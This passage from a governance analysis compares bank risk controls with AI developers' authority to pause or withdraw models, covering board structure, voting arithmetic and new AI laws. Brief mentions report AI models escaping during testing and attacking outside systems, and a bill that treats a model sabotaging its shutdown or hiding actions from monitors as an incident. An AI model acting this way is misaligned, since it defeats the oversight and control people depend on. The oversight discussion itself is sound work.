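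The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that the two boards were identical except for Kolter, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. If the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit's directors can remove the company's directors only by removing themselves. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, but two directors still can't outvote the rest.

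The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his argument. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The group still thought the new structure was contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

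### What directors may put ahead of profit

Directors of an ordinary company already have considerable freedom to accept a loss now for the company's long-term good. They can delay a dangerous product on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the business. They would find it harder to justify a delay that would protect the public but leave shareholders worse off even in the long run.

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation may overrule its chief executive. They must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A court will generally accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a sensible person could defend. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have the same freedom.

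The law allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require it. A board that gives most weight to profit can usually defend that balance too. Members of the public can't sue because the directors owe them no legal duty. Shareholders who own enough shares can sue, but they lose the most from a pause.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its charter than the general law imposes. Suppose its directors have to decide on a model that would earn $4 billion in the next six months but might help criminals attack hospitals. The charter requires them to disregard the $4 billion, which the general law would let them weigh against the danger.

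Directors may not be able to leave the money out completely. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, that staying ahead requires chips, and that the $4 billion would pay for them. The money would then count as a means to the mission. Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its promise to pause.

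The rule also names the company's board and the members of the SSC, but doesn't expressly cover decisions the chief executive makes as an executive. It therefore has the most effect when a dispute reaches the directors, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee.

### Shares, listings and idle chips

The people who could punish a board for a pause have more at stake now than in 2023. OpenAI has grown from about 770 employees to about 4,500, and employees and outside investors own more than half of it. Sutskever left in 2024 but kept his stake, which he testified was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, up from about $5 billion six months earlier, according to CTech. He also said that he hadn't worried about losing his equity during the crisis, but few people can judge their own motives well when that much money is involved.

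The nonprofit faces this pressure too, because it owns a little over a fifth of the company and a higher share price gives it more to spend on charitable work. Even honest directors might hesitate to make a decision that would cut the value of a medical research fund by billions.

A board that acts in the months before a stock market listing will face the most united opposition, because everyone who holds shares is waiting for the same event, much as OpenAI's staff were waiting for the Thrive sale. After the listing, employees can sell whenever the rules allow, so a single board decision is less likely to block their only chance to sell. But those who have sold are rich enough to resign, and investors' reaction to a pause shows up in the share price within minutes.

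OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are a partial counterexample. Axios noted that the company announced them while it and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, so its leaders were willing to slow down at an awkward time. But they made that decision themselves, without any director having to force them.

Developers also owe money for computing power whether or not they use it. Anthropic's reported deal with SpaceX, for example, costs nearly $600 million every two weeks. A partial pause wastes only part of that, since the chips can serve customers or run other work. A board that wants a long halt in all training would have to explain to lenders and investors why the company is paying for computers it isn't using.

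The longer an AI developer delays, the more customers and researchers it may lose to rivals with newer models. A bank in trouble can lose depositors in a similar way, but depositors leave because they think the bank is unsafe, whereas an AI developer may lose customers and staff because it is being careful.

### Staff who want a pause

Employees don't always push for speed. By August 2026, several people who had led work on safety or ethics at OpenAI had recently left. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused.

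Freedman's claim is plausible, but he is an outsider and gave no figures, and Axios didn't report why the four had left. If he is right, the threat of resignations that brought Altman back in 2023 also helped to slow the company down three years later. OpenAI needs its researchers, and they can leave because it is too reckless or because it has dismissed a leader they like.

Staff who want caution have less leverage than the signatories of 2023, who acted together within a day, made one clear demand and had been promised jobs. Safety researchers who resign one at a time, for reasons they may not be free to discuss, give a board much less to respond to. They also have fewer places to go, because to keep working on the most capable models they have to join another company racing to build them.

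Their departure may make the next pause less likely. The researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could raise them because they still worked there and had seen the tests. Toner, who lost her board seat in 2023, called the summer's pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. A voluntary pause depends heavily on whether the people who would ask for more time still work at the company.

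## Which arrangements help the authority hold?

Someone who wants to stop a model or a trading business has to keep their job long enough to do it and reach people who will listen. Bank regulators have tried several ways to make both possible. Researchers have tested few of them directly, so much of the evidence comes from cases where an arrangement failed.

### Making a risk officer hard to remove

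A chief executive who can dismiss the chief risk officer (CRO) can override the CRO's objections without answering them. In *Corporate governance* (2026), the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards for banks, recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, and review the CRO's performance, pay and budget. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. These are guidelines, and each country applies them as it sees fit.

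Disclosure helps most when a CRO's removal would come soon after a dispute. If a CRO opposes a large deal on Monday and loses the job by Friday, investors and the supervisor will ask why, and a chief executive who expects those questions may keep the CRO. But the chief executive can persuade the CRO to resign for a generous payment, and the bank may not count that as a removal.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) gave a board committee the power to dismiss its chief risk officer (CRO), but had no CRO for eight months of 2022. The Basel Committee sets no deadline for filling the post. A bank could easily avoid this gap by naming a deputy who takes over the CRO's powers on the day the post becomes vacant.

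Most AI developers have no such officer to protect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practices from other dangerous industries. Eight developers scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described one in detail, and it hasn't published who may dismiss its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The closest equivalent to the Basel rule is OpenAI's promise to notify two attorneys general before it materially changes the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but that protects a board committee, not an employee.

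The Basel Committee wants a bank's chief risk officer to hold no other senior post and to run nothing that earns revenue. In 2024, Anthropic instead made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the RSO was supposed to make decisions or to challenge other people's.

This ambiguity can cause trouble months after a release. According to the Basel Committee, a CRO who helps approve a loan is in a difficult position if the loan later deserves criticism, so some banks let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. Similarly, an RSO who approved a model in March would have to admit a mistake in order to ask for its withdrawal in June. An RSO who had only a veto could say in June that the evidence had changed.

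### A direct line to the board

The Basel Committee says the CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executives present. The earlier comparison of 372 US banks gives this some support, though the banks chose their own arrangements.

At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee had never met the chief risk officer (CRO) alone. A right to a private meeting is weaker if someone has to request it, because the chief executive can infer from the request that something is wrong. If the board meets the CRO privately every month, whether or not there is news, nobody has to ask, and the chief executive can't infer anything from the meeting having taken place.

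OpenAI's executives brief the SSC, but the company hasn't published a rule that lets its Safety Advisory Group meet the directors without executives present. Anthropic sends complaints about the RSO to a director, which is useful, but it hasn't published a similar route for an RSO who has a complaint about the chief executive. OpenAI's history suggests why such a route would help, since Ilya Sutskever resorted to a disappearing email in 2023 even though he was a director.

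### Personal liability in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can punish executives for a failure in the part of the firm they run. Regulators must show that the firm broke a rule, that the executive was responsible for the activity, and that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Senior managers must also follow their own conduct rules. The regime covers a bank's top team, including the manager who maintains its recovery plan.

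The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) shares enforcement with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave. They have punished few people under the regime. It led to one enforcement action in its first seven years, according to the compliance news service GRIP. A later penalty was only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*, by the law firm A&O Shearman.

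| Senior manager | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | £642,430 | He tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | £81,620 | He oversaw a move to new computer systems that disrupted service for millions of customers |
| Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | About £119,000 | The bank broke limits on large exposures and kept poor records |

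None of the three was punished for failing to activate a recovery plan or close a business, so the cases offer little evidence on whether liability would make anyone do either. The amounts were also modest, whereas TSB itself paid £48.65 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Hunter's case is the most relevant to a wind-down. The law firm Linklaters points out in *New SMCR fine* that the PRA spared Wyelands a fine because the bank was winding down and short of money, but fined Hunter anyway. An executive therefore can't count on a firm's collapse to avoid a fine.

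Between 2022 and October 2024, the FCA took action in two cases involving senior managers and closed 28 (93%) without action, according to figures the law firm HSF Kramer obtained from the regulator. The FCA's chief executive wanted only a third of all cases to end without action. Enforcement may have picked up since. Ashurst, another law firm, found that seven of 45 newly opened investigations into individuals involved senior managers, including three chief executives.

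The threat of punishment can work even when few people are punished, and firms under the SMCR say it does. When the PRA (2020) surveyed 140 firms, around 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey reached less than 10% of regulated firms. A well-chosen sample can be that small, but a bigger problem is that the firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked.

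Liability may also attract the wrong people. Someone bold enough to stop a profitable business may turn down a job that carries a personal fine, leaving it to someone who keeps perfect records and never upsets the chief executive. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the PRA found that the regime had made recruitment less diverse, which is a little evidence for this worry. Mondaq describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions, in which the banking association UK Finance found that banks had become more cautious about risk, as the regime intends. Managers who are cautious about risk will sometimes stop things, but the surveys don't distinguish them from managers who are afraid of the chief executive and won't. The legal test probably helps here, because a manager who warned the board in writing and was overruled has a much better claim to have taken reasonable steps than one who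 kept quiet.

In June 2026 Britain's FCA proposed higher fines on individuals after tribunals had cut several of its penalties, including one on Staley in a separate case (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*). But in October the regulators proposed to loosen other parts of the regime. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. Managers would remain personally responsible. The FCA acknowledged that the changes could leave regulators with less information and so raise risk.

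An AI developer can't copy this arrangement by itself, because a company can't give a regulator the power to fine its executives. It could still adopt the signed statement of which executive is responsible for which decision. California's law on AI safety frameworks provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, but they apply to the company, not its executives.

### Pay that the firm can withhold or take back

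A bank defers part of a bonus for years so that it can cancel that part if the work turns out badly. It can also reclaim money already paid, but this is harder because the executive may have spent it or may go to court.

Britain recently weakened its rules on deferred pay. The longest minimum deferral period for senior managers used to be seven years. The PRA had proposed five years, according to its *PS21/25* (2025), but the final rule is four years for everyone whose decisions can seriously affect the bank's risks. A&O Shearman reports that the rule took effect on 16 October 2025. Banks may also start paying the deferred part in the first year. If a bank pays it in four equal yearly instalments, only half is still at risk after two years.

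Banks also have to defer less of a large bonus. They used to defer 60% of the whole of any bonus above a threshold, but that rate now applies only to the part above £660,000, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*. On a £1 million bonus, the 60% rate covers £340,000. In return, the regulators want pay to follow performance more closely. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* strongly encourages firms to take risk-management failures into account when they set bonuses. Firms and regulators can still reclaim bonuses after misconduct, according to Briefly's *Bankers to receive bonuses faster under post-crisis rule change*.

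Four years is long enough for many banking mistakes to surface, since they tend to show up when interest rates or house prices change direction. It is harder to say how long an AI developer should wait. A model that attacks outside systems may do so within weeks, but thieves could copy a model's weights and not use them for years.

The form of the pay matters as much as the delay. Suppose an AI executive has $20 million in shares that can't be sold for four years, and a pause would cut the share price by 10%. Pausing would cost the executive $2 million. Deferral has made this person think like a long-term shareholder, who still has reasons to take risks at the public's expense. A fixed cash sum, payable in four years unless a serious safety failure comes to light, wouldn't shrink because of a pause.

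The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft don't provide for anything like this, though individual contracts may. Such an arrangement would be fairly easy to adopt, since it requires no regulator and no change to who decides.

### Staff who report a danger

The engineers who run a system often see trouble before any officer does. The Basel Committee wants banks to let staff raise concerns confidentially, including with banking supervisors, and the board to be responsible for protecting those who do from reprisals.

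Staley's fine shows why that responsibility belongs with the board. He was chief executive when he tried to identify the letter's author, so a confidential channel that ended with one of his subordinates would have offered little protection. Meta's planned procedure has this weakness, because the Chief AI Officer receives every report. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy.

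A protected report doesn't stop anything by itself, however. An inquiry can take weeks while training continues, and the employee may be complaining about a decision that broke no rule. Protected reporting works much better when the person who receives the report can order a short halt while someone looks into it.

### Rehearsing the decision

Some banks rehearse their recovery plans, and the exercises have exposed faults in escalation. Among AI developers, Stelling and colleagues singled out the chipmaker NVIDIA for committing to "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans. OpenAI has given drills a lower priority, although a drill might have exposed its broken automatic shutdown before the escape of September 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to exercises that included a pause in training.

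A developer can hold more realistic drills than a bank can, because it can restart a training run from a saved copy. It could stop an actual run for an hour, at a time known only to a few people, and measure how long the order took to arrive. This would leave some chips idle and annoy the team, but it would also get staff used to runs stopping without anyone being in disgrace.

A one-hour halt tests the procedure and the contact list, but not whether the chief executive would accept a two-month halt just before a launch. A board could test that slightly better by running an exercise in which the chief executive has to argue for stopping a real product while looking at its real sales figures.

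### How many people should have to agree?

Giving one officer the power to stop work is simple and fast, but that officer may be wrong, or may have grown too close to the people building the model. Spreading the power among several officers can reduce both problems or worsen them, depending on how many must agree.

Suppose three officers review each project. Each has a 0.7 probability of spotting a real danger and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm about a safe project, and their judgements are independent. If any one of them may stop the work, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

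| Who must agree to stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 34.3% | About 0.01% |

Requiring all three members to agree makes the group about half as likely to stop a dangerous project as one officer acting alone. This rule is also the easiest to corrupt, because if the chief executive wins over one member, the group can never stop anything. If any one member could stop the work, the other two would still catch 91% of dangers.

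The one-officer rule produces many false stops, which may erode the staff's respect for the officers. If ten projects in every 1,000 are dangerous, the officers would stop nearly all ten, along with about 141 safe ones, and the staff would learn that 14 stops out of 15 were unnecessary. After a year, people would start looking for ways around the officers. If two officers had to agree, they would stop about eight dangerous projects and seven safe ones.

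In this example, the one-officer rule catches roughly two more dangers but causes 134 more false stops. The rule is worth having if missing a danger does more harm than about 70 false stops. That is easily true when a stop means pausing one test for an hour, but may well be false when it means withdrawing a product that hospitals use. A developer can therefore let any one officer halt a workload but require two to withdraw a product.

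A bank or AI developer can also let any officer stop work for a day but require a second officer to agree before the stop is extended. Long stops over false alarms would then be rare. But the second officer may fail to see a real danger, so staff must spend the day gathering evidence that could change that officer's mind.

These figures assume that the officers judge independently, but officers who share a bonus, a boss and a launch date don't. In a quarter of dangerous cases, for example, the launch might matter so much to all three that none of them objects. If each officer spots the danger with probability 0.93 in the remaining cases, each one's average is still about 0.7, but the one-officer rule catches only 75% of dangers instead of 97.3%. The group misses danger about nine times as often because all three fail on the same occasions.

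A fourth officer with the same bonus would hardly change this. A fourth whose pay and career don't depend on the launch would raise the figure to about 92.5%, even if that person were no better than average at spotting danger. So a company gains more from adding one person with different incentives than from enlarging the committee with people who have the same ones. Shared information can cause a similar problem, since three officers who read the same flawed test report will probably make the same mistake.

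### A stricter rule for restarting

The same arithmetic applies when officers consider whether to restart. If the danger is still there and any one of the three may approve a restart, there is a 65.7% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. If all three must approve, the chance falls to 2.7%. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop the work and require several to restart it.

It is even less safe to assume the officers are independent at this point, because they have spent weeks in the same meetings and know exactly what each day costs. One of the people who approve a restart should have had no part in the project, and the team should have to show what it has fixed. In the earlier invented example, a head of training decided alone that four repairs out of six were "adequate". Requiring a second signature from someone with no deadline to meet would at least have led to a conversation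 about the other two.

The Basel Committee's general rule that more than one person should take key management decisions, even at small banks, also supports a stricter rule for restarting than for pausing. But neither EU recovery law nor the main AI developers' frameworks include such a rule, and nobody appears to have tested whether it leads to better decisions.

Such a rule could also backfire, because an engineer who is only 20% sure of a danger will hesitate to report it if every stop leads to three weeks of paperwork. A company can reduce this problem by letting work resume quickly once staff have proved that an alarm was false, and keeping the stricter procedure for dangers that were real or that nobody could explain. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already makes this distinction for stopping work.

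### Risk functions and auditors for AI developers

Several researchers have proposed bringing the banks' division of labour to AI companies. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the three lines of defence (business units, risk function and internal audit) to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors could tell the board whether the company's risk management works. He also warned that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice.

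Experts broadly agree on how AI developers should look for dangers. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 51 of the 92 experts approached rated 50 statements about good practice. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use models, and have testers attack the models. These measures produce warnings or limit misuse, but they don't determine who may stop work after a warning. The survey also measured opinion in 2023, not whether the practices work.

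Developers have been slower to build the organisation around those tests. Stelling and colleagues gave the typical developer 20% for risk governance, while a company that matched the best practice of every rival would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap in any area they examined. Only G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal management committee for risk. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them builds models. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit. The scores measure what companies write down, which may differ from what they do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

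Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make the most practical proposal, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance, including release gates, escalation and powers to override. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance cost less and delay development less. They also stay valid for longer, because a company changes its chain of command less often than its models.

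Auditors need access to secrets to do this well, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team in which a permanent head of audit sees the most sensitive material and outside specialists see only what they need. The head of audit should report to the board, because an insider who depends on the chief executive for promotion would be easy to capture.

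An annual audit could also miss three major models, since they were coming out roughly every 110 days when the paper appeared. That matters less for questions about authority, because an auditor could take the last ten warnings and establish who received each one, how long they took to decide and who approved the restart.

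## Can a public authority force the decision?

When a bank's board refuses to act, the supervisor can give it orders, replace it and, as a final step, take control of the bank. No authority has a comparable set of powers over an AI developer. Most AI laws require companies to publish plans and report incidents. The few powers to stop a model apply mainly to its sale or use, so the developer can usually keep training it.

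### What a supervisor can make a bank do

Under the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, a supervisor can step in before a bank has broken any rule if the bank's finances are worsening so fast that it will probably breach its requirements soon. One possible trigger is capital within 1.5 percentage points of the required minimum. The supervisor may already know that the board has declined to use its recovery plan, because the bank must report that decision.

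The directive's 2014 text, which the 2026 amendments partly revise, sets out increasingly severe steps:

1. The supervisor can order the board to carry out measures from the recovery plan by a deadline, change the bank's strategy or call a shareholder meeting. It can also require the bank to remove individual leaders who are unfit for their posts.
2. If the bank's finances have deteriorated significantly and such orders won't be enough, the supervisor can require it to replace its senior managers or its whole board.
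3. If new leaders wouldn't be enough either, the supervisor can appoint a temporary administrator to work with the board or take its place, normally for a year at most.
4. The authorities can declare the bank failing or likely to fail. If no private solution would save it in time and the public interest requires resolution, the resolution authority takes over. It can then sell the bank and impose losses on shareholders and creditors.

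The European Central Bank used the third step in January 2019, when it appointed three administrators to run Banca Carige, an Italian bank. Shareholders had failed to approve a €400 million capital increase, and most of the directors had resigned. But a bank can fail too fast for administrators to help. In June 2017 depositors drained Spain's Banco Popular of cash, and within a day the authorities had declared it failing and sold it to Santander for €1.

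American law ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital, in a system called prompt corrective action. A bank with too little capital must submit a plan to restore it. If capital falls further, the regulator can order the bank to sell shares or dismiss directors and executives. Once tangible equity drops to 2% of assets, the regulator generally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship. Congress wanted to stop regulators from waiting in the hope that weak banks would recover, as many had done in the 1980s.

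These triggers depend on reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised just before it failed, because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. Its supervisors had other powers and knew about many of its faults. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

Supervisors hesitate for some of the same reasons boards do. News of an intervention can start a run, and the supervisor will then get the blame. The Swiss supervisor repeatedly pressed Credit Suisse to prepare for a sale, but left its leaders in charge until the takeover.

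### When the threat works

The prospect of losing control can change the decision, as the earlier example of a troubled bank shows. Acting would have left the manager with €2 million in past pay, but waiting was worth €2.1 million on average, so the manager waited.

Now suppose the supervisor may notice the delay, remove the manager and order the sale. If the manager keeps all the past pay, removal leaves €2 million, the same as acting, so the manager still does better by waiting unless removal is certain. If removal also costs the manager half the past pay, even a 10% chance of it is enough to make the manager act. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × €1 million plus 0.9 × €2.1 million, or €1.99 million, which is less than the €2 million from acting.

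A threat to force the decision works only if being forced is worse than volunteering, and this applies to the shareholders too. They had €6 billion if the bank acted and an average of €7.2 billion if it waited. An order to make the same sale later at the same price wouldn't deter them from waiting, because it would cost them nothing. A takeover that wiped out their shares would deter them once its chance rose above about 17%.

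The threat of losing the bank can also make a board more secretive. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions to stay within its own limits, and a board that expects to lose the bank has a stronger reason to do the same. That's why bank supervisors send their own examiners to inspect the books.

### Telling the government and obeying it

The following table separates what AI developers have to disclose from what a public authority can stop.

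| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must disclose | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | Risk documents and serious incidents, to the Commission | The Commission, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A safety framework, and incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
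| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | Nobody |
| US export controls | In force | No general duty | The Commerce Department, by restricting foreigners' access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill in a House committee | Incidents within 15 days | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about responsibility inside the company. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It separates responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and checking the whole process. Under the code, the executive responsible for monitoring shouldn't also run research or product development. That would seem to rule out a chief science officer, the executive Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

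Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as withholding or withdrawing it. But they make that judgement themselves, and the code lets them choose which executive is responsible for it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance in their published safety frameworks and to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. These reports go to officers and directors at least once a quarter, but no officer or director receives a report in which they are accused. Meta's planned procedure lacks this safeguard.

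The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final deal with the governor dropped the ban. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank in 2023 but has no similar power over an AI developer.

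Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may well find that a company ignored its own rule for halting a model, but probably not until months later.

Such duties still help, because a company that must report an incident can't quietly carry on as before. They also give a future authority the information it would need to intervene. But a developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and continue with a dangerous training run without breaking the disclosure rules.

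### What the European Commission can withdraw

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes these as new powers to inspect models, restrict market access and fine providers.

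The Commission could therefore force a developer to choose between fixing a model and losing its European customers. It would have much less power over a model that the developer only trains and uses in California, because the AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Withdrawing a model in Europe also would not oblige the company to stop selling it elsewhere.

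### The American order of June 2026

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models, under a law that Congress didn't write for AI safety. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

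An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

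Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports, and officials had often used such letters for chip sales to China. An order covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

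The episode shows that a government can stop a popular product within hours, without the consent of a chief executive, board or trust. But a law about foreigners' access is poorly suited to AI safety. It produced a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its customers by nationality. A similar order might have little effect on a developer that trained a dangerous model with American staff and kept it inside the company.

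### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a more direct power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical means to cut off users and shut down their systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

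Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A bank supervisor can act when trouble is likely, but the Secretary would have to determine that an incident "has occurred".

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but a law that responds to a breach should clearly cover it.

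The bill might also not cover new models. It applies to a company that offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If officials treated each model as a separate system, OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, couldn't qualify before 2027. The Secretary could change the definitions by regulation, and would probably need to. None of the measures listed in the bill mentions stopping a training run.

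The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a separate version in September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked quick passage. The title is an overstatement, since Paul blocked only a faster Senate procedure and the House bill is still pending.

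### Should the company decide at all?

When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the journalist Jasper Jackson approved of the decision but objected to the company making it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), published in *Transformer*, argued that no private company should decide whether its own potentially dangerous model is safe to release. Customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI's rivals had good reason to exploit the delay. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether to allow their release.

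His argument doesn't depend on OpenAI behaving badly, because a company that makes the right choice in September can make the wrong one in March after a poor quarter. But he wrote about releases, and the 2026 cases at OpenAI show that a model can attack outside systems before its release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in his November 2026 proposal, which would let the government block training as well as releases. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how this might work. An agency, or testers it licensed, would examine models for dangerous abilities. The agency could stop a model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares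 the result to a licence to train.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes instead that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, according to Parekh. The difference suggests roughly how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to wait too. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day, but named no government role or means of enforcement.

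David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small custom models can't.

Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. Suppose audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $40 million would spend half. Congress can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as the Kill Switch bill does for systems that cost less than $100 million in computing power to train. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, and an exemption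 that protects start-ups would exempt those models too.

Another reason to suspect the companies' motives is that a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. However, the proposed waiting period would also give slower companies time to catch up, which the leader might not welcome.

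Many employees asked for something more modest. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a slowdown, backed by a third party, rather than a pause.

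### Why chief executives can't simply agree

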